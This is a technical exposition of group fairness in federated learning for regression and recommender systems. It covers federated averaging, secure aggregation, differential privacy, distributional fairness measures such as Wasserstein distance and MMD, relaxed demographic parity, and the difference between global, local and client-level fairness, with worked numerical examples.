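# Group fairness in federated learning for regression and recommender systems

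## Federated learning and group fairness in the yes-or-no case

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A server sends the clients the current model, each client improves it on its own records, and the server combines the improved versions without receiving the records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One of their motivating examples was a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, where the training data is everything a person types, including passwords.

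Group fairness is the requirement that a model treat groups of people, such as women and men, alike in some measurable respect. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as gender, race or age, is called the sensitive attribute. Checking the requirement means comparing people, and in federated learning different clients often hold those people's data. Researchers have studied this mostly for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether to lend or hire. They have done much less work on models that recommend items or predict a number, such as a wage, an insurance premium or a length of hospital stay.

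### Federated averaging

Training a model means choosing its parameters, a long list of numbers $w$, so that its predictions land close to the known answers. A loss function scores each miss; for a predicted wage it could be the squared difference between the prediction and the true wage. Suppose there are $K$ clients, client $k$ holds $n_k$ records, and all of them together hold $n$. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss on client $k$'s records. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, looks for the parameters that minimise

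$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w).$$

Because of the weights $n_k/n$, this weighted sum equals the average loss over all the records pooled together. A hospital with 9,000 patients counts nine times as much as one with 1,000. Training then runs in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each chosen client makes one or more passes over its own records in small batches. After each batch it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers its own loss, a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent.
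3. The client sends its new parameters back.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by its number of records, and starts the next round from the average.

If every client took one step on all its records before reporting, the average would match an ordinary training step on the pooled data. Clients do the extra local work in step 2 to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one step per round.

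Local steps point roughly the right way when each client's records are a random sample of the whole population, because $F_k$ then approximates $f$. Real clients' data are rarely like this (researchers call such data non-IID), and $F_k$ can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. A client with mostly men's records, for example, moves the parameters towards whatever predicts men well. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that weighting clients by size can make this worse, since a large client has a large influence whether or not its people resemble the population.

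FedAvg trains models that predict numbers the same way it trains models that give yes-or-no answers. For example, with squared error as the loss, it can train a wage model using the same procedure it uses for a loan classifier.

### Clients that are devices and clients that are institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, which are almost always online and can take part in every round. In cross-device learning, the clients are up to $10^{10}$ phones or similar devices. The server cannot address a particular device, each device will probably take part only once in a given task, and 5% or more of the participants drop out of a typical round.

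Most large working systems are of the device kind; Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, list Google, Apple and Meta as operators. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federated projects between institutions. They found that adoption there is still limited, more often because of trust, contracts and privacy law than because of the algorithmic problems that most of the research addresses.

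Whether a client can compare groups on its own depends largely on whether it is an institution or a device. A hospital can compare the women and men it treats, but a phone usually holds only one person's records, and so only one group's. Institutions also tend to hold the data on wages, premiums and hospital stays, so fair federated regression belongs mainly to the institutional setting, which has fewer working deployments. A recommender trained on people's viewing histories fits naturally on devices.

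### Two definitions for a binary decision

Write $\hat Y=1$ for a positive decision (the loan is granted), $Y$ for the true outcome (the applicant does or does not repay) and $A$ for the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. With two groups $a$ and $b$, the usual measure of a violation, used for instance in *LoGoFair* (2025), a method for correcting the decisions of a federated classifier, is the gap

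$$\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)\bigr|.$$

Equalized odds compares only people with the same true outcome. It holds when $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,\,Y=y)$ is the same for every group $a$, both when $y=1$ and when $y=0$. In the loan case, women who would repay get loans as often as men who would repay, and women who would default get them as often as men who would default.

Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. If women in some population repay loans more often than men, a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Critics of demographic parity object that it ignores merit, while its defenders want it when they distrust the recorded outcomes or aim for equal representation.

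### Why the binary case suits federation

Demographic parity for a binary decision is a comparison of fractions, and a fraction needs two counts. Take three banks with invented figures:

| | Women | Women approved | Men | Men approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 330 |
| Bank 2 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 120 |
| Bank 3 | 500 | 160 | 100 | 36 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 390 | 1,000 | 486 |

Each bank sends four numbers. The server adds up each column and gets approval rates of 39.0% for women and 48.6% for men, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. These are exactly the results it would have found with all 2,000 applications on one computer.

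The banks send counts because averaging their own gaps would not give the gap in the combined population. Their gaps are 5, 10 and 4 points, which average 6.3, or 5.7 if the server weights the banks by size. Whether fairness should hold in the combined population or inside each bank is a separate question. Equalized odds also uses counts, but each bank first splits every group by true outcome, so it sends eight numbers instead of four.

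The standard privacy tools also work on sums. A bank may not want the server to know that it approved only 30 women. Secure aggregation, a protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), hides the individual numbers and reveals the total. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. Say banks 1 and 2 share 512, banks 1 and 3 share 340, banks 2 and 3 share 75, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. For approved women, bank 1 sends $200+512+340$, which wraps to 52. Bank 2 sends $30-512+75$, which wraps to 593, and bank 3 sends $160-340-75$, which wraps to 745. Each message looks random, but their sum is 1,390, which wraps to 390, the true total. The full protocol adds a second layer of masks and a way to recover when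 up to a third of the clients drop out midway. It suits federated learning because federated averaging needs only sums from the clients, as *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) notes of Google's production system.

A total can still give someone away. If an outsider knows every applicant but one, the total reveals the last. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the released result. Formally, a randomised procedure $m$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one person's records and any set $G$ of possible results,

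$$P[m(d)\in G]\le e^{\epsilon}\,P[m(d')\in G]+\delta .$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, people can infer little from the result about whether a given person was in the data. The system provides this guarantee by scaling down any contribution above a fixed size (clipping), then adding noise in proportion to that size.

Noise distorts approval rates more in small groups than in large ones. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a count of approvals shifts the approval rate by about one percentage point in a group of 1,000 people and by about 25 points in a group of 40.

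Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning*, built a training method, FPFL, from these pieces. Each client sends the usual gradient of the loss (the direction in which to change the parameters) and, for each group, the number of people, the sum of some fairness quantity over them, and that sum's gradient. Secure aggregation adds these up across clients, the system adds noise, and the server updates the parameters to reduce both the loss and the group gap. Secure aggregation can only compute sums, which the authors call a crucial limitation, and they designed the method around it. The method also needs fresh totals at every step, so it doesn't take many local steps per round as FedAvg does.

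They tested FPFL on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They measured fairness by comparing each gender's false negative rate, the share of people earning more than \$50,000 whom the model misclassifies, with the overall rate. Ordinary training on pooled data left a gap of 7.1 points. Federated training widened it to 12.1, and adding clipping widened it to 16.9. FPFL with clipping and noise reduced the gap to 0.1 and reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for private federated training without the fairness term.

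On a second task, recognising handwritten digits with far fewer clients, the noise was so large that accuracy fell to 9.3%, about what random guessing among ten digits gives. One cause is that a rate divides one noisy sum by another. When the authors recalculated the noise as if the population were 100 times larger and used more clients per round, FPFL cut the accuracy gap between groups from 15.7 to 7.4 points but lost about 5 points of accuracy.

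Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state that their method can handle regression, but both of their tests use classification. The extension to regression is easy to derive for mean parity, which requires only that the groups' average predictions match. The fairness quantity is then the prediction itself, so each client sends the sum of its predictions for each group, and the server can compare the groups' averages.

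### What a cut-off hides

The simplest way to apply this framework to numeric predictions is to split them at a threshold. Wages become "above \$50,000" or "not above", and the same counts can then be used. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In an invented example, a model predicts yearly wages, in thousands of dollars, of 22, 28, 33, 38 and 44 for five women and 26, 29, 36, 52 and 67 for five men. The women average 33 and the men 42.

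| Cut-off | Women above | Men above | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 points |
| 40 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 points |
| 50 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points |

With the cutoff at 30, the model is perfectly fair by the binary definition, even though men's average predicted wage is 9,000 higher than women's. The binary definition also doesn't account for the size of a difference, so adding 100,000 to each of the two highest predictions for men would not change any entry in the table.

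The gap between two groups can even change direction depending on the cut-off. Suppose one group's predicted insurance premiums are 480, 490, 510 and 520, and another's are 300, 400, 600 and 700, so that both average 500. Four people in the first group and two in the second have premiums above 450. Two people in each group are above 500, and only two people, both in the second group, are above 550. Someone who checks only one of these cut-offs will report that the model overcharges the first group if they check 450, neither group if they check 500, and the second group if they check 550.

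Sometimes parity at a cut-off is the right thing to check. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted income below some line, parity at that line is what applicants experience. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue that parity over the whole distribution of predictions is often too strict for regression and can greatly reduce accuracy. They require it only at chosen thresholds or quantile levels, such as the median or the top tenth. Their setting is not federated, but at least the fixed-threshold version should carry over, because a group's count above a fixed threshold can be summed across clients.

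How to check fairness depends on how the prediction is used. When it sets a wage or a premium, the exact amount affects the person, so no single threshold stands out as the one to check. Measures that compare the groups' whole distributions avoid choosing a threshold, but each client then has to send more than two numbers per group.

### How much of the field is binary

Salazar and colleagues searched Google Scholar for titles that contain "federated" together with a word such as "fair", "bias" or "equal". They found 231 works and judged 48 of them, dated from 2020 to March 2025, to be specifically about group fairness. Most of the 48 deal with binary classification, and 33 use the Adult dataset to predict whether income exceeds \$50,000. The survey's summary table includes one method built for recommendation, F²PGNN, and the survey ends by naming regression as a direction for future research.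 A title search can miss papers that treat fairness under another name, so the counts are a better guide to proportions than to the total number of papers.

Much of the newer work keeps the binary definitions. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) and *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) both define demographic parity through the rate of positive predictions, and *FedPF* (2025), on the trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy, restricts predictions to 0 and 1. *FedFACT* (2025) extends to several classes. Its server can still work from counts, because a table of predicted against true classes for each group contains all the information needed for the fairness constraints. Continuous outcomes such as wages or premiums have no such finite table unless someone first divides them into ranges.

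## Measuring fairness when the prediction is a number

When a model predicts a wage or the length of a hospital stay, an analyst can compare groups by their average predictions, the whole distribution of their predictions, or the size of the model's errors. The analyst can also compare only people whose true outcomes are equal. The same model can pass some of these checks and fail others. Federation complicates all of them, so we assume for now that one analyst holds every record. As before, $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true outcome and $A$ the sensitive attribute.

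### Equal averages

Mean parity holds when $E[\hat Y\mid A=a]=E[\hat Y\mid A=b]$ for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$. The size of a violation is the difference between the two averages, in the units of the prediction.

Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay, in days, for five patients in each of two groups:

| | Predicted stays | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group $a$ | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 |
| Group $b$ | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 8 |

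Mean parity holds exactly. Suppose the hospital arranges home care for everyone with a predicted stay of more than 10 days. Two of the five patients in group $b$ get it, and nobody in group $a$ does. Any rule that depends on the extremes has the same problem. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025) point out in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* that two sets of predictions with the same average but different variances count as fair under any criterion built on averages.

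### Equal distributions

Demographic parity for a numeric prediction requires $\hat Y$ to have the same distribution in every group. The cumulative distribution function $G_a(t)=P(\hat Y\le t\mid A=a)$ gives the share of group $a$ with a prediction of at most $t$. If everyone with a prediction above a cut-off $t$ receives a positive decision, the rates of positive decisions in groups $a$ and $b$ differ by $|G_a(t)-G_b(t)|$. Demographic parity means that this gap is zero at every cut-off. When it isn't, the violation can be expressed as one number in several ways.

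**The largest gap.** The simplest takes the worst cut-off:

$$\sup_t\,\bigl|G_a(t)-G_b(t)\bigr| .$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines demographic parity as the case where this statistic is zero. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, whose 2019 work on fair regression is the usual starting point, instead limit the gap between each group and the whole population. With two groups of equal size, that gap is exactly half the gap between the groups. Their training method also has to divide the continuous outcome into steps, which Feng and colleagues count as a limitation because it adds approximation error.

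**The Wasserstein distance.** Let $Q_a(u)$ be the quantile function of group $a$, the prediction found at rank $u$ between 0 and 1. For numbers, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ compares people at the same rank in their own groups:

$$W_p(a,b)=\left(\int_0^1 |Q_a(u)-Q_b(u)|^p\,du\right)^{1/p}.$$

$W_1$ is the average gap across ranks and $W_2$ is the root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to large gaps. $W_\infty$ is the largest gap at any rank. $W_1$ also equals the area between the two cumulative curves, $\int|G_a(t)-G_b(t)|\,dt$, so it adds up the binary parity gap over all cut-offs, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap at any single cut-off.

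**Maximum mean discrepancy.** MMD compares samples through a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how alike two predictions are. A common choice is $e^{-(x-y)^2/2h^2}$, where $h$ sets how close two predictions must be to count as alike. Draw $X$ and $X'$ independently from group $a$'s predictions, and $Z$ and $Z'$ from group $b$'s. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(X,X')]+E[k(Z,Z')]-2\,E[k(X,Z)] .$$

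If the distributions match, the predictions for two people from the same group are on average no more alike than those for two people from different groups, and the expression is zero. With the kernel above, it is zero only when the distributions match. With the kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, it equals the squared difference between the groups' average predictions, so it tests only mean parity. Rychener and colleagues chose MMD for training fair models because it is convenient to compute.

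Here are all of these for the hospital patients:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0 days |
| Largest gap between cumulative distributions | 0.4 |
| $W_1$ | 2.4 days |
| $W_2$ | 2.8 days |
| $W_\infty$ | 4 days |
| MMD, with $h=2$ days | 0.57 |

The measures can rank the same two models differently. If the longest prediction in group $b$ rises from 14 days to 40, the largest cumulative gap stays at 0.4 while $W_1$ rises from 2.4 to 7.6 days. If a model predicts 8.0 days for everyone in one group and 8.1 for everyone in the other, the largest cumulative gap is 1, its maximum, because a cut-off of 8.05 separates the groups completely, but $W_1$ is 0.1 days.

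The measures also differ in their units. A tolerance on a Wasserstein distance is an amount people can debate, such as one day or 2,000 dollars. A tolerance on the cumulative gap is a share of people. Converting wages to their logarithms changes the Wasserstein distance but not the cumulative gap. An MMD value has no unit and depends on $h$, so "MMD below 0.05" means little unless the kernel is specified.

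### Equal errors

Rychener and colleagues write the common group criteria in a single form. Each criterion assigns every person a score, specifies which people to compare, and requires the score to have nearly the same distribution in each group. Demographic parity uses the prediction as the score and compares everyone. What they call risk parity uses the loss on each person as the score.

Most work on regression uses a weaker version, error parity, which requires only the average loss to match. With squared error, that is

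$$E[(\hat Y-Y)^2\mid A=a]=E[(\hat Y-Y)^2\mid A=b].$$

Whether a model satisfies risk parity, which requires equal average loss across groups, can depend on the choice of loss. Suppose a model is off by 5 for all four people in one group, and by 0, 0, 0 and 10 in another. The mean squared error is 25 in both groups, so risk parity holds under squared loss. The mean absolute error is 5 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so risk parity fails under absolute loss.

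Both kinds of loss also ignore the direction of the error. An insurer that overcharges every customer in one group by 50 dollars and undercharges every customer in the other by 50 satisfies error parity and risk parity. For prices and wages, the average signed error, $E[\hat Y-Y\mid A=a]$, is therefore worth reporting alongside the average squared error.

Another difficulty is that some groups are harder to predict, perhaps because their outcomes depend on things nobody recorded. Say the best achievable mean squared error is 4 in one group and 9 in the other. A model can reach error parity only by predicting worse for the first group, which helps nobody. Bounded group loss, the other criterion that Agarwal, Dudík and Wu proposed, avoids this by setting a ceiling $\zeta$ on each group's average loss:

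$$E[\ell(\hat Y,Y)\mid A=a]\le\zeta\quad\text{for every group }a .$$

If the ceiling on each group's error is $\zeta=9$, the model's errors of 4 and 9 are acceptable. No model can meet a ceiling of 8, and the remedy is better data on the second group. Training a model to meet the ceiling amounts to improving it for the group with the highest error.

### Comparing people with the same true outcome

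For numeric predictions, equalized odds requires $\hat Y$ to be independent of $A$ given $Y$. Among people who earn 50,000 dollars, the predictions for women and men should have the same distribution, and likewise for every other true wage. This takes two comparisons when the outcome is yes or no, but a continuous outcome requires one for each possible value, and a dataset may contain only one person who earns exactly 50,000 dollars, or none.

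The usual fix is to divide the true outcome into ranges, or bins, and compare people within each bin. Wide bins can produce false alarms. Suppose a model predicts every wage perfectly, which satisfies equalized odds by definition. In the bin from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars, three women earn 42,000, 44,000 and 46,000 and three men earn 54,000, 56,000 and 58,000. The men's average prediction in that bin is 12,000 dollars higher, so the check falsely shows a violation. Splitting the bin at 50,000 leaves only women in one half and only men in the other, so neither half allows a comparison.

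In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off for a closely related criterion, parity among students of equal underlying ability. They treat ability as continuous and assume it can be worked out from the students' records. Their method divides the ability scale into equal intervals and corrects the predictions within each. The number of intervals that balances the two problems grows roughly as the cube root of the sample size $n$, and their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. The bound also assumes that the distribution of predictions changes gradually with ability, since otherwise even a narrow interval mixes people who are not comparable. Binning by the true outcome should face the same trade-off, although their theorem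 covers only ability.

An analyst can avoid bins by measuring conditional dependence directly. One such measure is conditional mutual information,

$$I(\hat Y;A\mid Y)=H(A\mid Y)-H(A\mid Y,\hat Y),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about a person's group that remains once the listed quantities are known. To estimate it, train one classifier to guess the group from the true outcome alone and another to guess it from the true outcome and the prediction. If the prediction doesn't help, the measure is zero and equalized odds holds. The estimate is only as good as the classifiers, and a weak second classifier can make an unfair model look fair.

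Calibration within groups conditions on the prediction instead of the outcome:

$$E[Y\mid\hat Y=v,\,A=a]=v\quad\text{for every value }v\text{ and group }a .$$

A wage model is calibrated within groups if, for example, women with a predicted wage of 50,000 dollars earn 50,000 on average, men with that prediction do too, and the same holds at every other predicted wage. To check this, the analyst has to bin the predictions. When predictions are used to set prices or wages, calibration rules out systematically overcharging or underpaying a group at any prediction level. It doesn't guarantee useful predictions, because a model that assigns every woman the women's average and every man the men's average is also calibrated.

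### When true outcomes differ

Averaging the calibration condition over all predictions in group $a$ gives $E[\hat Y\mid A=a]=E[Y\mid A=a]$. A model that is calibrated in each group can therefore satisfy mean parity only if the average of $Y$ is the same in every group. The same is true of demographic parity, which is stricter than mean parity.

The conflict with error parity is less absolute. Suppose the wages of 900 men and 100 women follow distributions of the same shape, but the women's wages are 20,000 dollars lower throughout. As with loans, a perfect model satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, here by 20,000 dollars at every rank. It also satisfies error parity and calibration.

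Demographic parity requires the model to give both groups the same distribution of predictions. The distribution with the lowest total squared error, called the barycenter, has a quantile function that is the average of the groups' quantile functions, weighted by group size. It lies much closer to the men's distribution because there are nine times as many men. Men's predictions fall by 2,000 dollars and women's rise by 18,000. The mean squared error, with wages in thousands, becomes 4 for men and 324 for women, so error parity no longer holds. A man and a woman who both earn 50,000 now get predictions of 48,000 and 68,000, which violates equalized odds. The predictions are also no longer calibrated.

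Error parity and demographic parity are compatible here if the common distribution is halfway between the groups. Every prediction is then wrong by 10,000 dollars. The error is 100 in both groups, but the average error over everyone rises from 36 to 100. So a designer can have both kinds of parity by accepting worse predictions for most people.

The smaller group's predictions also tend to move furthest in more complex settings. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) simulated three groups making up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population. When they halved the largest gap between the groups, the smallest group's predictions moved by 1.58 and the largest group's by 0.54.

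### Is full demographic parity too strict?

For two groups and squared error, the smallest possible increase in mean squared error from full demographic parity is $r_a r_b D^2$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the groups' shares of the population and $D$ is the $W_2$ distance between the distributions of their best unconstrained predictions. This formula follows from a decomposition that Wang and colleagues derive. The increase is $\tfrac14\times 8=2$ in the hospital example and $0.09\times 400=36$ in the wage example.

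Charpentier and colleagues object that much of this loss can be unnecessary. Full parity changes predictions in parts of the range that nobody is concerned about, even when the groups differ only in the upper tail. They add that fairness rules usually refer to a few summary points. The European Union's pay transparency directive and Britain's gender pay gap regulations require medians and quartiles, and lending audits compare approval rates at the cut-offs that lenders use.

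Three 2026 proposals relax the requirement in different ways. The table applies each one to the hospital patients. Its last column gives the average squared change in the predictions, which equals the added mean squared error if the original predictions were the best possible.

| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 0 |
| Full parity | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 2.0 |
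| Parity at the 10-day threshold | 6, 7, 8, 9, just over 10 | 2, 5, 8, 10, 14 | 0.1 |
| Parity above 10 days | 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 | 2, 5, 8, 10, 12 | 0.9 |
| Approximate parity, $W_2$ halved | 5, 6.5, 8, 9.5, 11 | 3, 5.5, 8, 10.5, 13 | 0.5 |

**Parity at chosen points.** Charpentier and colleagues let the designer pick thresholds $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and shares $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_M$, and require

$$P(\hat Y\le z_m\mid A=a)=\ell_m\quad\text{for every group }a\text{ and every }m .$$

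For a continuous distribution, this is the same as requiring every group's quantile at level $\ell_m$ to equal $z_m$. The table uses one threshold, 10 days, with a share of four fifths. In a looser variant, the designer fixes only the thresholds, and each group's share at each threshold must equal the overall population's. Another variant requires parity at every value in an interval. Adding thresholds brings the requirement closer to full parity, and the two are the same when every possible value is a threshold.

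They tested the approach by correcting the output of an ordinary model on simulated data and on crime rates in 1,994 American communities. Parity at the quartiles typically reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distribution did, and the loss grew as they added thresholds. They show the size of this difference only in plots, without giving numbers. The loss also depends on the shares and thresholds chosen, and it can be large if they are far from where a group's predictions naturally fall.

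Like any single cut-off, a chosen threshold can miss a disparity. For example, the original hospital model already passes at 8 days. A correction can also change decisions abruptly near the cut-off. At 10 days, one patient in group $a$ qualifies for home care because of a tiny change in the prediction. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend publishing the chosen points and testing alternatives.

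**Parity in the upper tail.** Some decisions affect only people with high predictions, such as intensive monitoring for patients at high risk. For these, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the cumulative distributions to agree at every value from a threshold $\alpha$ upwards:

$$P(\hat Y\le t\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y\le t\mid A=b)\quad\text{for all }t\ge\alpha .$$

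In the stricter version, the designer also fixes the share $p$ of each group at or below $\alpha$. In the relaxed version, $p$ is the value that loses the least accuracy. The table shows the tail rule at 10 days with $p$ set to four fifths, which is also the relaxed version's value. People above the threshold get the average of the groups' quantiles at their rank, and the rest keep their original prediction, capped at $\alpha$. The matching measure of unfairness is the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions at or above $\alpha$, which becomes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic if $\alpha$ is low enough to cover everyone.

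Le Nhat and colleagues tested the relaxed version on students' grades, crime rates and Californian house prices. Lowering $\alpha$ reduced both accuracy and the gap over the whole distribution, so the method covers the range from the uncorrected model to full parity. They too report the accuracy gain in plots. The correction can distort the distribution of predictions near the threshold. In one simulation, one group had no predictions in a band just below $\alpha$, and the other had a cluster just above it.

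**Approximate parity.** Wang and colleagues keep the whole distribution in view but allow a tolerance $\epsilon$, so that $W_p(a,b)\le\epsilon$ for every pair of groups. For two groups and squared error, the best correction leaves the weighted average at each rank alone and reduces only the gap between the groups. How it does so depends on the distance. The original gaps between the hospital groups, rank by rank, are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 days. If the tolerance is half the original distance:

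- $W_2$ shrinks every gap by the same proportion, to 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2.
- $W_1$ subtracts a fixed amount from every gap, here 1.5 days, and leaves 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.5.
- $W_\infty$ caps the gaps at 2 days, which gives 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2.

With $W_2$, the added error is $r_ar_b(D-\epsilon)^2$. Halving the gap therefore adds a quarter as much error as removing it, and each further reduction of the same size adds more error than the one before. Wang and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in simulations with two groups, where half the tolerance removed nearly half the gap and caused about a quarter of the extra error.

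They also report results on real data from 207,019 working adults in the 2018 American Community Survey for California. The model predicted the logarithm of income, and the groups were White and non-White people. Before any correction, the model explained 58.2% of the variation in log income on new data, and the average gap between the groups at equal rank was about 0.19, or roughly a fifth of income. Full parity removed more than 90% of that gap and lowered the explained variation by 0.78 percentage points. With the tolerance at about half, the gap halved and the model regained 61% of the lost accuracy, compared with the 73% predicted by the formula. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the correction procedure, which loses a little accuracy because it estimates each person's rank from a sample.

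This weakens the objection for at least one realistic task. Full parity increased the error only a little there because the groups' predictions were already fairly close, and the increase grows with the square of the distance between them. Wang and colleagues simulated three groups with true averages set far apart, and the mean squared error was 1.14 with the loosest tolerance, 1.78 at half the original gap and 3.67 under full parity. An analyst can estimate $r_ar_bD^2$ from an existing model's predictions before deciding whether to relax the parity requirement.

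With more than two groups, the measured gap also depends on which groups are compared. When Wang and colleagues split the Californian sample into White, Black and Asian adults, the largest gap on new data was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance they tried. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, and an audit that compared each group only with them would have missed this gap.

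All three relaxations adjust a trained model's output and require each person's group membership to do so, but law or company policy may forbid using it. In Charpentier et al. and Le Nhat et al., the adjustment itself requires no true outcomes, only a sample of people with known groups and predictions.

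## Fairness inside each client and fairness across the population

Demographic parity requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. When many clients hold the records, one must choose whose predictions to compare. Rychener and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. $P_k^a$ denotes the distribution of predictions that group $a$ receives at client $k$.

- Global group fairness holds when the groups have the same distribution of predictions after pooling everyone at every client.
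- Local group fairness holds when $P_k^a=P_k^b$ at each client $k$ separately.
- Client fairness holds when the people of each client, taken together whatever their group, have the same distribution of predictions as the people of every other client.

None of these fairness notions implies another. In Rychener and colleagues' example, two clients are the same size and each has equal numbers from groups $a$ and $b$. Each group's predictions at each client are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. At client 1 the mean is 1 for group $a$ and 0 for group $b$, and at client 2 the means are swapped. In the pooled population, half of each group's predictions come from the distribution with mean 0 and half from the one with mean 1, so global group fairness holds exactly. Within each client, though, the two groups' predictions differ by 1 at every quantile.

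That example separates global from local fairness. Small changes to the means and the group shares give the other cases:

| Means at client 1 ($a$, $b$) | Means at client 2 ($a$, $b$) | Where the groups are | Global | Local | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | half of each group at each client | holds | fails | holds |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | half of each group at each client | holds | holds | fails |
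| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 80% of $a$ at client 1, 80% of $b$ at client 2 | fails | holds | fails |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | half of each group at each client | fails | fails | holds |

Local group fairness and client fairness together guarantee global group fairness, because every group at every client then has the same distribution.

The appropriate scope depends on the use. Rychener and colleagues suggest client fairness for an app that rates photo quality on many phones, since each user expects some good ratings. They suggest local group fairness for companies that share a model for ranking job applicants, since each company wants to avoid discriminating among its own applicants. For banks that jointly score borrowers, they suggest global group fairness. Local group fairness has no meaning on a phone that holds only one person's records.

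Choosing the wrong scope can make the model worse. Rychener and colleagues simulated ten clients with a yes-or-no outcome and the swapped pattern from the table's top row. A perfect classifier exists for this data, and it satisfies global parity but violates local parity at every client. Training with a penalty on each client's own gap distorted the model, and shrinking the gaps inside clients did not reliably shrink the global gap.

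### Why client gaps do not add up to the global gap

Federated averaging works because the overall loss is a weighted sum of the clients' losses. A fairness penalty with the same property would be very convenient, because each client could measure its own gap and the server would average the results. Rychener and colleagues prove that no such penalty exists. Let $\nu_k$ be client $k$'s share of all records, $D$ any distance that is zero only between identical distributions, and $\rho$ any non-decreasing function that is zero only at zero, such as squaring. The convenient property would be

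$$\rho\Bigl(D\Bigl(\sum_k\nu_kP_k^a,\ \sum_k\nu_kP_k^b\Bigr)\Bigr)=\sum_k\nu_k\,\rho\bigl(D(P_k^a,P_k^b)\bigr)$$

for all weights and all distributions. Put the swapped example into it. On the left, both groups have the same pooled distribution, so the value is 0. On the right, each client compares a normal distribution of mean 1 with one of mean 0, so both terms are positive. With the squared $W_2$ distance, the equation becomes $0=\tfrac12+\tfrac12$.

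The proof covers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the Wasserstein distances and MMD with the usual kernel. Reweighting the clients does not help, because a sum of positive terms is positive.

No formula can recover the global distance from the clients' local distances, even if it also uses client sizes and group shares. In the table's top and bottom rows, every client has the same size, the same group shares and the same local distance of 1, yet the global distance is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. Clients therefore have to share something more about their predictions. In Rychener and colleagues' training algorithm, for instance, the server sends every client a small sample of predictions drawn from all of them.

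### Each group has its own client weights

The sums inside the left-hand side above weight clients by size for both groups. That is correct only if every client has the same mix of groups. In general, group $a$'s global distribution weights each client by the share of group $a$ found there:

$$G_a(t)=\sum_k\pi_{k|a}\,G_{k,a}(t),\qquad \pi_{k|a}=\frac{n_{k,a}}{n_a}=\nu_k\,\frac{P_k(A=a)}{P(A=a)},$$

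where $n_{k,a}$ is the number of people from group $a$ at client $k$, $n_a$ is their total, and $G_{k,a}$ is the cumulative distribution of their predictions. Rychener and colleagues' algorithm uses these weights, and the proof is unaffected because the groups are balanced in its example.

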